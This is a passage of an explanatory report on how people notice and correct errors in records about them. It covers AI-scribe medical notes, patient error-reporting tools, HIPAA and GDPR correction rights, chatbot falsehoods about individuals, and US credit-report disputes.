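Eggs and Jäckle also describe an American survey of young people with a similar fault, in which only about a third of 610 people corrected the wrong information. There were no payment records in that case, so some of the others may have been right not to correct it. In both surveys, people had to interrupt an interviewer who assumed the false statement was true. A reader asked by a clinic to look for mistakes should do better, and one with a helper better still, as in the coached reviews of credit reports described later under credit disputes.

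### Altered statements

In harder tests, psychologists secretly change a person's answer and then ask them to explain it. Failing to notice the change is called choice blindness. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) reviews this research. In an early experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, then received the photograph they had rejected. They noticed the switch only 26% of the time.

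Later experiments used material closer to what a record contains. Passers-by in a city centre talked to two strangers who worked for the researchers, then picked each of them out of six photographs. The researchers swapped one of the chosen photographs, and people failed to notice in 41% of cases. In another study, people rated how often they had symptoms such as unpleasant thoughts on a five-point scale. The researchers shifted two of the ratings by two points, and about 63% of people accepted both changes.

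For his master's thesis, *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, Cochran (2015) showed students a slideshow of a theft and asked ten questions about it. He later showed them their answers with three of the ten altered. A student who had said the thief was five feet ten, for example, might read that they had said six feet. At the end, only 4% mentioned anything that clearly related to the change. The figure was 36% when it included everyone who found anything odd or guessed the study's purpose from a list of four. These percentages understate what a careful reader could do, because half of the students believed they were reading another person's answers and so had less reason to compare them with their own.

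In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) made much larger changes to what 54 people had said about a filmed kidnapping. The changes averaged more than half the length of the answer scale, but most participants still missed them. The same paper describes a study in which people caught 90% of the changes to their answers about their own past misconduct.

| What the researchers or survey changed | How many people noticed |
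|---|---|
| Answers about one's own past misconduct | 90% of the changes |
| Photograph of a person one had just talked to | 59% of the changes |
| Ratings of one's own psychological symptoms | 37% of people noticed at least one of two changes |
| Whether one had been receiving a benefit | 36% of people |
| Details of a theft in a slideshow | Between 4% and 36% of people |

The studies measured noticing in different ways, so the order matters more than the exact figures. The order is also imperfect, since people missed at most 6% of the swaps in a laboratory version of the photograph experiment that used filmed crimes. Still, people seem good at rejecting a false claim about something important that they have or haven't done, and poor at catching a change in a detail or a degree. If that carries over to AI-written records, most readers would catch an invented drug habit or a diagnosis of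 diabetes, but many would miss a cough that lasted six weeks instead of four, or a symptom recorded as happening "often" when they had said "sometimes".

Most participants also had no reason to suspect an error. Those in the choice experiments had just given the answer themselves and believed they were seeing it again. Patients know that somebody else wrote the note and, if it is labeled, that software drafted it. Both facts should make them more suspicious.

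### Reading a false account can change memory

People who miss a false statement may come to believe it. In Cochran's experiment, the students answered the ten questions again after reading the altered version. When their answers to the altered questions changed, they moved towards the false version 81.5% of the time. The researcher had moved the altered answers by four points on a 15-point scale, and the students' answers shifted by about one point on average. Answers to the unaltered questions moved in either direction about equally often.

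*Memory blindness* (2016), by Cochran and others, included a second experiment in which people picked a suspect from a line-up and then saw an altered version of their choice. According to Stille and colleagues, 54% of those who did not notice chose differently when they saw the line-up again, and 57% of those who changed did so in line with the alteration. About three in ten of the people who missed the alteration therefore changed their choice in line with it. In the symptom study, people who had accepted the raised ratings still rated those symptoms higher a week later, while people who had noticed did not.

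Cochran and colleagues connect this research to an Oregon murder case. In 2003 somebody shot Sheryl Hilde and her husband at a campsite, and he died. Police questioned her in hospital while she was medicated and could not speak, and their leading questions ended with her identifying Samuel Lawson, a man she had seen at the campsite earlier. About a month later she failed to pick him out of a line-up. A week after that she did not remember the hospital interview, but she reviewed her answers from it and came to remember Lawson as the gunman. At the trial she said she had always known it was him. A court convicted Lawson in 2005, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014. Her injuries and the leading questions might explain much of this even if reading the record had no effect, and the researchers admit that nobody can know what happened in a single case.

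A patient who reads a false note and does not object may later repeat it to another doctor, who writes it down again. The second record then looks like independent confirmation of the first, although both come from the same error. The risk is greater when police officers show a witness an AI-drafted summary of an interview, because the witness may repeat the summary's mistakes in court.

The danger is a reason to collect the person's own account before showing them the record. The suggestion that patients write down what they wanted to discuss before opening the note would help, and so would a form they fill in before the visit. *Ten years on*, a review of patients' part in diagnosis, describes a form from the open-notes researchers that lets patients give their own version of their medical history for the doctor to include in the note. If the patient and the note later disagree, staff have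 an earlier account for comparison that the note cannot have influenced. If there is a recording, they should check it first.

### Errors in the subject's favour

Someone who notices an error may have a reason not to report it. Ruth Hadley, the school cook, would probably object to "current smoker". If the note had said she never smoked, she might not have mentioned it, particularly if an insurer was going to read it. A man claiming compensation for a bad back has little reason to point out that his doctor has recorded more pain than he described.

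Pre-filled tax returns are a close comparison, because the tax office fills in the figures and asks the taxpayer to correct them. In an experiment that Fonseca and Grimshaw published in 2017, British taxpayers complied less when the pre-filled figures understated what they owed. Some may have been careless, but correcting such an error also means paying more tax.

The German survey suggests that people don't always defend a convenient untruth. The 74 households whose reminder was right had all previously failed to report a benefit they were receiving, and people often find being on benefits embarrassing. When the interviewer mentioned the benefit, 68 of them agreed that they received it. However, they had little to lose by admitting this in a survey.

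A record holder therefore cannot treat silence as agreement when an error would benefit the subject. A clinic could sensibly check such entries against another source, for example pharmacy records for medicines. It could also ask a neutral question, such as "Have you ever smoked?", without showing the existing entry. The answer may still be untrue, but the patient has to give a false answer instead of leaving a false entry in place.

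### AI-written notes and AI reading aids

None of the studies above tested people on AI-written records, so they do not show what share of the errors in such records people would notice. They suggest that patients would notice some of the examinations that AI scribes invent, but might miss many omissions and small changes of detail.

Researchers could measure directly how many errors patients notice by planting errors in AI notes. They would have to alter a separate copy, so that a false allergy, for example, never got into the working record. They would also have to tell each patient afterwards exactly which statements were false, since the memory experiments suggest that a patient who missed an error might otherwise go on believing it. Using recordings to count the errors the AI makes on its own avoids both problems but takes more work.

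Chatbots might help people understand their notes. In the second London survey, only 40.7% of users said they definitely understood the information on the portal, and 49.4% said they understood it to some extent. People complained about jargon and not knowing whether a test result mattered. A chatbot could tell Hadley that "crackles at right lung base" means the doctor heard a noise low on the right side of her chest. If she remembers him listening longer on the left, she would then have a reason to ask whether the note names the wrong side.

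A chatbot could also find conflicts between two documents in seconds if the patient has both. The patient with three affected lymph nodes found the error by comparing a summary with a detailed report. Another American patient found that a note gave a measurement as 25 mm when the ultrasound report gave 2.5 mm. Automated comparison would most help patients with little medical knowledge.

The chatbot can find contradictions within a note or between the note and another document, but it can't tell when a note records an examination that never happened, because it wasn't at the appointment. It is also unlikely to notice what the note leaves out, since AI models did little better than chance at spotting omissions even when they had the transcript.

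A chatbot that helps patients read their notes could even reduce how many errors they find. If it turns the note into a short, friendly summary, it may drop the sentence that is wrong, or explain a false statement so well that the patient accepts it. An aid meant for checking should first ask what the patient remembers, then go through the note's own sentences one at a time, with an explanation beside each. Researchers could test this by giving the aid to half of a group of patients and counting the real errors and mistaken reports from each half.

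## Reporting and correcting errors in medical notes

Patients do not report about half of the mistakes they notice in their medical notes, including ones they consider serious. In 2016, Barbara Lam and others surveyed patients, and families of child patients, at two academic medical centres in the northeastern United States. According to a summary by the research group OpenNotes, 1,434 (17%) of the 8,648 respondents who had read a note thought they had found a mistake, and 627 of those called it serious. Just over half of the 627 contacted their provider.

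The Norwegian figures are similar. Wang and colleagues found that half of the patients who noticed a mistake or omission did nothing about it, and a quarter waited until their next visit to mention it. By then another clinician may already have relied on the note.

Patients who don't report mistakes do not seem to think reporting is pointless, since 93% of Lam's respondents agreed that it makes care safer. The most common barrier was not knowing how to report a mistake (61%), which a clinic can fix with a link and a sentence of explanation. The next most common, not wanting to seem like a troublemaker (34%), is harder to fix because patients have to go back to the doctor they have corrected.

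The odds of speaking up were half as high among respondents who identified as Black, Asian, another race or more than one race as among white respondents, and 42% lower among those in poorer health than among healthier ones. The health gap may exist because sick people depend most on their doctors' goodwill. Adolescents and young adults find errors about as often as adults do, but fewer of them report what they find. According to *Patient identification of diagnostic safety blindspots*, note readers with less formal education, and those who leave decisions to their clinicians, were less likely to report a problem that could affect a diagnosis.

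### Reporting tools in patient portals

The best-documented attempt to make reporting easy is a pilot at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in 2014 and 2015, described in *What Patients Value About Reading Visit Notes* (Gerard, Fossa and colleagues, 2017). Patients of two primary care teams received an email when a note was ready. Each note ended with a "My Feedback" link to a nine-question form, which asked whether they understood the note and the care plan, whether anything looked inaccurate, and whether they had praise for the clinician. Staff from the hospital's Patient Relations department read the replies, passed safety concerns to the clinician and recorded whether anything changed.

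*A patient feedback reporting tool for OpenNotes* (Bell, Gerard and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of giving patients a form for feedback on their medical notes. Of 6,225 invited patients, 2,736 (44%) read their notes, and one in 12 of those readers used the form, sending 260 reports. About 60 reports (23%) raised a possible safety concern, nearly always a possible mistake in the note. Clinicians judged 64% of the safety concerns to be definite or possible safety problems. Of the cases that staff confirmed with the patient, 57% led to a change in the record or in care.

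Readers probably didn't use the form to report most of the mistakes they noticed. If 17% of the 2,736 readers noticed a mistake, as in Lam's survey, that would be about 465 people, but only about 55 reports named a possible one. The true gap is smaller because the form covered only notes by participating clinicians, some patients will have telephoned instead, and people who answer surveys about mistakes may be more likely to have found one.

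The figures are encouraging for a clinic worried about workload. According to OpenNotes, 41 doctors took part, so each received an average of about six reports in the year, one or two of which raised a safety concern. No doctor said the tool had made their work harder. But doctors could opt out of the pilot, and they wrote their own notes. A clinic whose AI scribe leaves more small errors would get more reports.

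Some patients liked the form because they thought it was confidential. One called it a way to react to a provider without "causing trouble". But the project had told patients that staff might contact both them and their provider if a report raised a safety concern. A form can help patients who fear seeming like troublemakers, but they should know before they use it who will see their name.

The same group later ran an online reporting system in the United States at an adult academic hospital, a children's hospital and a community hospital network. The adult hospital had probably also run the pilot, so the two sets of figures may overlap. Another test, described in Physician's Weekly, drew 232 reports from 6,594 patients who had read a note. In that test, 11% of the inaccuracies concerned the physical examination, including parts that the patient said had never taken place. AI scribes also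 record parts of examinations that never took place, so a form for AI-written notes should ask about this directly.

*Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* (Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund, 2026) examines a much looser design tried in Sweden. From 2015 to 2021, patients could attach a comment of up to 500 characters to a note on the national portal, but they could let staff see it only in the Uppsala region. They had to find a settings page and switch the function on at every login. Staff saw a small symbol in the record and did not have to read the comment.

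| System | How patients replied | Use | Share of replies naming a possible error | What happened to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston pilot | Nine-question form linked from the note | 260 reports in a year | 21% | 57% of cases confirmed with the patient changed the record or care |
| Three-centre system | Online form | 1,440 reports | 27% | 55% at the adult hospital and 67% at the children's hospital changed the record or care; no data from the network |
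| Uppsala comments | Free text attached to a note | 1,670 comments in six years | 36% | Nobody had to act, and nobody counted corrections |

At the two hospitals with data in the three-centre system, about one in six reports led to a change. Patients and families rated 58% of the possible inaccuracies as important. The most common types concerned symptoms (21%), past medical problems (21%) and medicines (18%). Only 15% concerned something important that was missing, although omissions are probably the most common type of error in AI scribe notes.

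When patients in Uppsala were given a text box for comments without an explanation, more than half of their comments had nothing to do with the content of the note. Patients reported symptoms, asked for painkillers and complained about rude doctors. Some greeted a clinician by name, evidently expecting an answer, and a few mentioned suicidal thoughts, although staff were not obliged to check the comments. Others wrote what a record holder would want to know, such as that the problem was in the left foot, not the right. Only 659 people in a region of about 400,000 used the function, and the portal's owners removed it at the end of 2021 because its software was obsolete.

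A reporting form should appear beside the note, with specific questions about errors and omissions. It should list who will reply and by when, and direct patients with urgent medical problems elsewhere. Patients who do not use portals need another way to report errors. *Ten years on* cites research in which interviews with hospital patients about breakdowns in their care revealed more than web-based methods did, so a question from a nurse may work better than a link for some people.

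### Asking before the visit

Clinicians can also ask patients for their own account before the appointment, so the note can reflect it from the start. OurDX ("Our Diagnosis") is an online questionnaire designed for this. Bourgeois, Hart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Partnering with Patients and Families to Improve Diagnostic Safety* that families received an emailed link five days before the visit, with reminders three days and one day before, and did not need a portal account. The form asked what they wanted to discuss, what had happened recently and whether they had concerns about the diagnosis, such as a delayed test or a doctor who had not heard their main worry.

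Families completed it before 7,075 of 18,129 visits (39%) to three specialist clinics at a children's hospital, and adults did so before 460 of 706 visits (65%) to a primary care clinic. One in 12 readers used the Boston form, a much lower rate, but the two measures differ because people had something to say before almost every visit and few had a complaint afterward. In a sample of 450 replies, *Patient and family contributions to improve the diagnostic process* (2024) found that 82% included information about symptoms or medical history.

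Asking everybody seems to change who speaks up. Among the families at the children's hospital, 25.1% of those who preferred a language other than English raised a concern about diagnosis, against 10.1% of those who preferred English. Among Black families the figure was 14.9%, against 9.2% among white families. In Lam's survey, where patients had to report on their own initiative, Black respondents were among those less likely to report. Part of the difference may be that these families had more to complain about. However, only 213 of the 5,731 participants preferred a language other than English, and those who did not reply were less often white or English-speaking than those who did.

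Clinicians mostly used what families wrote on the forms. Bourgeois and colleagues compared the forms with the finished notes and found that 65% of the notes included everything the family had listed as a priority and another 33% included some of it. An AI scribe could also use such a form, for example by flagging any listed concern that its draft doesn't mention. Ruth Hadley, the invented school cook, would have written that she was losing weight, and the doctor would easily have seen before signing that the note left it out.

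### Patients checking their own medicine lists

Patients are well placed to check their medicine lists because they know which tablets they take. In a pilot at Geisinger, patients commented on their list before a visit, according to the trade magazine For The Record. Patients requested a change on 89% of the completed forms. Pharmacists then telephoned the patients and accepted 67% of the requested updates.

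The main controlled evidence is *Effects of an online personal health record on medication accuracy and safety* (Schnipper, Gandhi and colleagues, 2012). The researchers randomised 11 primary care practices that all had the same patient portal. In one group, the portal prompted patients to check their recorded medicines and mark anything wrong, and the doctor could use the answers to update the list at the next visit. Patients in the other group got a different tool. Three weeks after a visit, the researchers telephoned 267 patients who had submitted a review and 274 matched patients from the other group. Two doctors who did not know each patient's group compared the recorded medicines with what the patient described.

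The share of each patient's medicines with an unexplained discrepancy was 42% in the review group and 51% in the comparison group. Discrepancies that could cause severe harm fell from 0.08 to 0.03 per patient, or about one fewer for every 20 patients who reviewed their list.

This is a modest improvement, since two-fifths of the medicines were still wrong in some way after the patient had checked them and seen a doctor. The analysis covered only people who had used the tool, so it lacks much of the protection that randomisation gives against differences between groups. Of 121,046 patients at the eligible practices, 3,979 joined the main trial. Patients who join a trial and complete a review are probably more organised than average, and matching may not fully correct for that.

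Later trials have been less encouraging. *The Use and Effects of Electronic Health Tools for Patient Self-Monitoring*, a systematic review, found three trials that looked at discrepancies in medicine lists or at recommended changes of treatment, and only Schnipper's showed an improvement in discrepancies. *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting* describes a trial of another tool at six clinics. Pharmacists found no discrepancies in the lists of 7.5% of patients at clinics with the tool and 7.6% at the others. More than nine in ten lists had discrepancies with or without the tool, so a patient who checks one is very likely to find something. The trials leave doubt about whether staff then change the list.

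In these projects, professionals upheld about two-thirds of patients' reports: 64% of the safety concerns in Boston, 67% of the medicine updates at Geisinger and 63% of the diagnostic concerns in OurDX. The three figures measure different things, and the Boston figure includes "possible" concerns. Still, a clinic planning a scheme could reasonably expect about one report in three to need an explanation instead of a correction.

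### The formal right to a correction

A patient whose informal request for a correction fails can make a formal request under the law. In the United States, this is an amendment request under the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). In the EU, it is a request for rectification under Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| | United States (HIPAA) | European Union (GDPR) |
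|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 60 days, with one extension of 30 days | One month, with an extension of two more for complex or numerous requests |
| Main grounds for refusal | The record is accurate and complete; another organisation created it; the patient has no right to see it | The data are accurate for their purpose; the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive |
| Form of the correction | An amendment attached or linked to the entry | A corrected entry, or a statement that completes it |
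| After a refusal | The patient can add a statement of disagreement and complain to the federal health department | The person can complain to the data-protection authority or go to court |
| Who else must hear of a correction | People the patient names, and others known to hold the information who might rely on it to the patient's harm | Every recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

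The Hospitalist's *Ugly news about open notes* lists the two most likely reasons for a provider in the United States to refuse a patient's correction request, which are that the record is accurate as it stands or that the provider did not create the entry. For the second reason, a family doctor who holds a copy of a specialist's letter can send the patient back to the specialist to have a mistake corrected, unless the specialist is no longer available to act.

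Some correction requests are easy to decide. *Requests for Amending Medical Records*, a guide for doctors from the insurer MICA, gives the example of a note that recorded normal breasts in a woman who had had one removed. Requests to change a doctor's opinion are harder, because even a mistaken opinion may explain the treatment that followed. For example, a doctor may have prescribed a drug after wrongly suspecting depression. The British data-protection regulator advises that a medical record should normally show both the mistaken diagnosis and the later finding, and that organisations should make clear which entries are opinions and whose they are.

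The EU's Court of Justice took a similar line in 2017, in a case about an Irish accountancy trainee who wanted to see a failed exam script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, but that accuracy depends on a record's purpose. The script was meant to record what he knew on the day, so the right to rectification did not let him correct his wrong answers afterwards.

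In March 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that authorities may ask a person for the evidence reasonably needed to show that an entry is wrong, in a case about the gender entry in a Hungarian asylum register. A patient who says that no examination took place will rarely have a document to prove it. The recording of the consultation may be the only evidence, and the clinic or its supplier holds it.

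### How many people ask, and how many succeed

Patients rarely make formal requests to amend their records. Hanauer, Preib and colleagues analysed every amendment request that one American institution received over seven years, in *Patient-initiated electronic health record amendment requests* (2014). Only about 0.2% of the people who asked for their records later requested an amendment. Patients sought to correct information they considered wrong in 77.8% of the requests, and the institution approved 49.7% of all requests.

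Half of the formal requests were approved, compared with the two-thirds that professionals upheld in the less formal schemes. This may be because people mainly use the formal route after staff have already said no, or when they want to remove something accurate but unwelcome. The study does not establish whether the refusals were right, because the institution judged requests about its own records.

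Most of these requests predate the federal rules that opened notes to nearly all American patients. Hall Render's *Health Care Privacy Law Takeaways for a Compliant 2026* (2026) reports that requests became more frequent and more persistent in 2025, and that many came from patients who disliked how something was documented, even where the entry was accurate when the clinician made it. The firm advises healthcare providers and so sees the difficult cases, which makes this weak evidence about the typical request, but the increase fits with more people reading their notes.

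### Who decides when software wrote the sentence

The Doctors Company's *Requests to Amend a Medical or Dental Record*, another insurer's guide, lets the practitioner decide whether to change the record. That makes sense when the practitioner chose the words and can explain them. But a practitioner who uses an AI scribe may have signed a sentence without reading it, and may have seen several hundred patients since.

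Suppose Hadley writes to say that she does not smoke. Her doctor doesn't remember the conversation, so he opens the note, reads "current smoker", and concludes that she must have told him so. He has used the disputed entry as evidence that it is correct. The experiments on altered statements suggest that reading the false note may also give him a false memory of the visit, just as it might give her one.

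A clinic can avoid some of this by asking the doctor what he remembers before showing him the note, and by having someone else decide disputes about what happened in the room. The doctor should still decide disputes about his opinions, but he should first say whether he holds the one in question. If the software wrote "patient appears anxious" and he never thought so, the entry is a false statement about what he thought, and the usual reason for refusing to amend an opinion, that it is a professional judgement, does not apply.

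American clinics probably cannot refuse to correct a note because the scribe's supplier created it. The supplier works on the clinic's behalf, and the clinician adopted the text by signing it. The supplier still needs to know about the error. Healthcare IT News' *1 in 5 patients have found errors in visit notes* describes older software faults that patients spotted, including one that gave the patient's date of birth as the date of every test or vaccination. Correcting one patient's file would have left the same fault in everyone else's.

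If a clinic kept the AI system's first draft, as California requires for police reports, it could see whether the software or the doctor introduced a sentence. That would help the clinic decide whether to report a fault to the supplier or talk to the doctor, but it would not show whether the sentence is true.

Sometimes no evidence remains to support either the note or the patient's account. Usually the clinic can safely record both versions, with a line explaining that software drafted the original and that the patient disputes it. This doesn't work for entries that trigger automatic warnings. If a patient disputes an aspirin allergy, leaving it in the record could lead doctors to withhold aspirin during a heart attack, and removing it could cause a dangerous reaction if the patient is mistaken. A doctor or pharmacist has to take a proper history or arrange a test.

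### The recording as evidence

A recording of the visit settles many of these disputes in minutes, if it still exists. An American clinic has 60 days to answer a request to amend a record, so a supplier that keeps audio for only about a month, as the Saucedo lawsuit alleges, might delete the recording before the clinic has to respond. With such a supplier, the recording would already be gone if a patient first opened the note six weeks after the visit.

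European patients can ask for a copy of a consultation recording while it exists, because it is personal data. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, they can also ask the holder to restrict the use of data they believe is inaccurate until the holder has checked it, and to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim. Few patients will know this, let alone act within a month. In the United States, the right of access covers records that providers use to make decisions about people, and it is less clear that a temporary recording qualifies.

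Rather than keeping every recording indefinitely, it would be better to start the countdown to deleting a recording when the patient can read the note, and stop it as soon as someone reports an error. Recordings include remarks about relatives and things the patient asked the doctor not to write down, and a thief would learn far more from them than from the notes.

Finding the relevant part of the conversation can also be quick. Abridge, the scribe in the Saucedo case, links statements in its drafts to the part of the conversation they came from. If a statement has no linked source, the reviewer has a strong reason to doubt it. Omissions take longer to check because they have no link to follow, so someone has to search the conversation for what the patient says they mentioned.

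The clinic has to keep the audio as well as the transcript, because the transcript may contain the mishearing that caused the error. Audio is especially valuable for patients who used an interpreter, since a second interpreter can listen to what the patient said in their own language. It is weaker evidence about physical examinations. A doctor can listen to a patient's chest without speaking, so silence on the recording does not show that the examination never happened.

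### Corrections that do not spread

The Doctors Company describes a man who told a practitioner that he had about five alcoholic drinks a week, which the practitioner recorded as five a day. Clinicians who received copies later referred to his daily drinking, and he eventually traced the confusion to its source and asked for an amendment. By then, correcting the original entry would not have fixed the later notes that repeated the error.

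The law partly deals with this. An American provider that accepts an amendment must make reasonable efforts to tell others who hold the information and might rely on it. Curi, an advisory firm for medical practices, reminds its clients that a provider who receives such a notice must amend its own record. But nobody has to search for the error in notes that other people wrote after reading the first one, so an organisation might comply fully and still leave "daily alcohol intake" in three specialists' letters.

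AI systems make such repetition faster. The software that drafts a note may also draft the referral letter and the patient's summary, so one mistake can appear in three documents within a minute. If a false statement appears in four places and staff have an independent 90% chance of correcting each one, they will correct all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

Corrected medical records can also mislead AI systems because they keep the original error. An American amendment is normally attached to the old entry, and Swedish law forbids staff to make the old text unreadable. This protects everybody, since a court can later see what a doctor relied on. A human reader sees the old entry and the amendment together, but an AI system summarising ten years of notes might pick up "current smoker" from the original and miss a correction filed as a separate document. If an AI scribe uses the chart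 to draft the next note, it could then repeat the error in a new entry with a new date and signature. How often this happens is unknown.

For that reason, correcting an AI-written note should involve more than attaching a statement to it:

1. Correct the structured fields first, such as the allergy list and the smoking status, because other software reads these.
2. Search the rest of the record for the same claim, including in different words.
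3. Mark the old text in a way that software can recognise as superseded.
4. Send corrected letters to everyone who received the wrong one.
5. Generate the summary again and check that the error has gone.

The last step takes a minute and is the most informative because it tests whether the earlier steps worked. The patient should also get a copy of the correction to show to anyone who still has the old version.

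### Chatbot statements with no entry behind them

Correcting errors this way requires a record that someone can open and change, and a chatbot's answer about a person may not come from one. A language model generates its answer word by word from numerical parameters learned in training, and no single parameter stores a fact such as the person's date of birth. The model can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

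Two of noyb's complaints against OpenAI have tested how the GDPR applies to correcting AI errors about people. noyb filed the first in Austria in April 2024 for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date but could filter answers that involved the person's name, which would also block everything else about the person. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which said in March 2025 that it was still handling it.

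The second, from March 2025, is the Norwegian complaint about the man ChatGPT called a murderer. The answer mixed the invented crime with true details, including the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. Neither complaint seems to have led to a published ruling on correction yet.

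Regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data at all. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store any, so people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that December that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to decide case by case. If the Hamburg view prevails, filtering the output may be enough. Otherwise a person might be able to demand changes to the model itself, which is technically much harder and can affect other answers.

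American law has offered less. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host, over an embezzlement allegation that ChatGPT had invented about him. The court did so partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it and because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

People in this position can do the most about copies of the claim. If a chatbot took the claim from a web page, they can ask the page's owner to correct it. If an employer or clinic has filed the answer, the usual rights apply to that file. Saving the question, the answer and the date also helps, because the next person to ask may get a different answer.

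## Disputes in credit reporting

Credit reporting in the United States is the longest and largest trial of subject review. Credit bureaus compile files on people's borrowing and sell reports from them to lenders, landlords, insurers and employers. Since the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, people have been able to dispute entries in their files. A dispute is a subject's formal claim that an entry is wrong, and the record holder must investigate it. Americans disputed 32 to 38 million items in 2011, while each of the schemes for reporting errors in medical notes drew fewer than 2,000 reports.

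The three largest US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, each had files on more than 200 million adults, according to *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), a report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises them. Each bureau received monthly updates on about 1.3 billion accounts from lenders, debt collectors and other firms, known as furnishers. Software assigned every account to a person by comparing names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers.

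AI systems don't write credit report entries, but the entries resemble AI-written records in that software assembles them and nobody at the bureau asks the person concerned whether they are true. A father and son with the same name and address can have each other's debts on their reports. A lender can forget to record a payment, or a thief can open an account in somebody else's name. The person the report describes is often the first who can notice these errors.

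### One dispute, step by step

Dana Pruitt, an invented borrower, owed $3,000 on a credit card. The lender agreed to accept $1,800 and cancel the rest, but her Experian report still shows $1,200 overdue. The general procedure below comes from the 2012 paper. The details about Experian come from the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025). Experian denies wrongdoing.

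1. *Pruitt gets her report.* The law entitles her to a free copy from each bureau every year. A lender that rejects her because of a report must tell her so, which entitles her to another.
2. *She files a dispute.* Experian's website asks her to pick a reason from a list. The list has no option for a settled debt, and the instructions tell people who have settled to choose "Account paid in full". She attaches the lender's letter confirming the settlement.
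3. *Experian decides whether to handle the dispute alone.* If an employee finds the letter conclusive, Experian can change the entry at once, but it does this in only a minority of disputes. In 2011 the three bureaus resolved or rejected about 15% of disputes without asking the furnisher.
4. *Experian sends the dispute to the lender.* It has five business days to do so, and normally uses e-OSCAR, a web platform that the credit bureaus own. The lender receives a one-page form with Pruitt's details, the account as Experian reports it and a code for the type of dispute. Experian turns her choice into code 106, a general query about the account's status and history, although e-OSCAR has a code for settlements. Company policy is to attach her letter, but according to the CFPB, staff sometimes leave such documents out.
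5. *The lender checks its own data.* An employee looks up the account and chooses one of four replies: the entry is accurate, change it, delete it, or delete it because of fraud.
6. *Experian acts on the reply.* It generally has 30 days from receiving the dispute to finish, and five more business days to send Pruitt the result. It must delete anything that it cannot verify. If the lender has changed the entry, the lender should also notify the other bureaus it supplies.

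### How a real error survives

Pruitt's dispute can fail at the fifth step even if nobody deliberately breaks a rule. Suppose the person who agreed the settlement never entered it in the lender's system. The employee who receives code 106 opens the account, sees $1,200 overdue and confirms that the entry is accurate. Because the lender's monthly reports to Experian come from that same account, the employee has shown only that Experian copied the lender's data correctly.

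This check catches errors that arise after the data leave the lender. If Experian had put another customer's account in Pruitt's file, the name or Social Security number in the lender's records would probably not match hers. The check is much less likely to catch the lender's own mistakes, or identity theft, in which the thief gives the lender the victim's real details. A third of the disputes sent through e-OSCAR in the last three months of 2011 concerned accounts that people said were not theirs, whether through a mistake or identity theft.

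A clinic would make the same mistake as Pruitt's lender if it answered a complaint by running its AI scribe again on the old transcript. If the software had misheard the patient, the second note would repeat the error, and the matching notes would seem to confirm it.

Better evidence from the subject can help correct a record only if it reaches the person who decides. In 2012 the CFPB found that the bureaus generally did not forward people's letters and bank statements to furnishers, although the law required them to pass on all relevant information. Instead, they sent one or two of 29 codes, and added up to 255 characters of explanation in about a quarter of disputes. The bureaus argued that the codes summed up most disputes fairly, and that attaching documents raised problems of technology, authenticity and privacy. E-OSCAR now accepts attachments, but the CFPB says Experian still uses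 codes that misdescribe disputes, such as "Claims account closed" when the person said they had paid.

The furnisher's answer also carries more weight than the subject's. According to the same lawsuit, Experian accepted furnishers' replies even when they were plainly improbable or when it had reason to think the furnisher was unreliable.

ProPublica (2026) followed a dispute that went wrong in this way. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found a $240,000 student loan on her credit reports that belonged to her former husband. Her score fell by about 85 points, which threatened her plan to move with her disabled father into a more accessible home. She disputed the entry twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, but did not address her documents. In December 2025 she wrote again, enclosing a letter from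 the loan's account manager saying she was not responsible. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the dispute came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026. TransUnion would not discuss her case, but said it could not change a furnisher's information without sufficient documents and clear instructions.

Debt collectors are an example of furnishers whose own records are poor. Lenders often sell unpaid debts, sometimes several times, and details can get lost at each sale. The final owner may not have the original contract or a record of the last payment. In 2011 people disputed 1.06% of the accounts that debt collectors and buyers reported, compared with 0.17% of credit-card accounts, and collections accounted for almost 40% of all disputes. Bad data are only part of the reason, because every collection entry also hurts the person's score, which gives people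 more reason to dispute even an accurate one.

The bureaus handle disputes over court records, such as bankruptcies, differently. The bureau or its contractor collects the record again from the court or government office, which has no stake in whether the entry stays and whose file did not come from the bureau. This can show that the bureau's copy is out of date or wrong, but the bureau can still match a record to the wrong person because few court records carry a Social Security number. For an AI-written note, the nearest equivalent is the recording of the visit, or a person who was there and did not sign the note.

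Even a dispute with good evidence may fail if it depends on a point of law. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, complains that courts have excused bureaus for leaving errors in place when the bureaus can describe the dispute as "legal". Pruitt's claim that the settlement cancelled her debt could arguably be described that way.

### What people find when somebody helps them

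The best estimate of how many people have errors in their credit reports comes from a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC recruited 1,001 people who matched the general public in demographics and credit scores. A study associate helped them look for errors in their reports from the three bureaus, 2,968 in total. The researchers encouraged them to use the ordinary procedure to dispute any error that could affect their credit standing, then compared the old reports and scores with the new ones.

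| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found at least one potentially material error | 26% |
| Disputed an error and had at least one report changed | 20% |
| Had a change in credit score as a result | 13% |
| Had an error that might affect whether they got credit, or on what terms | 5% |

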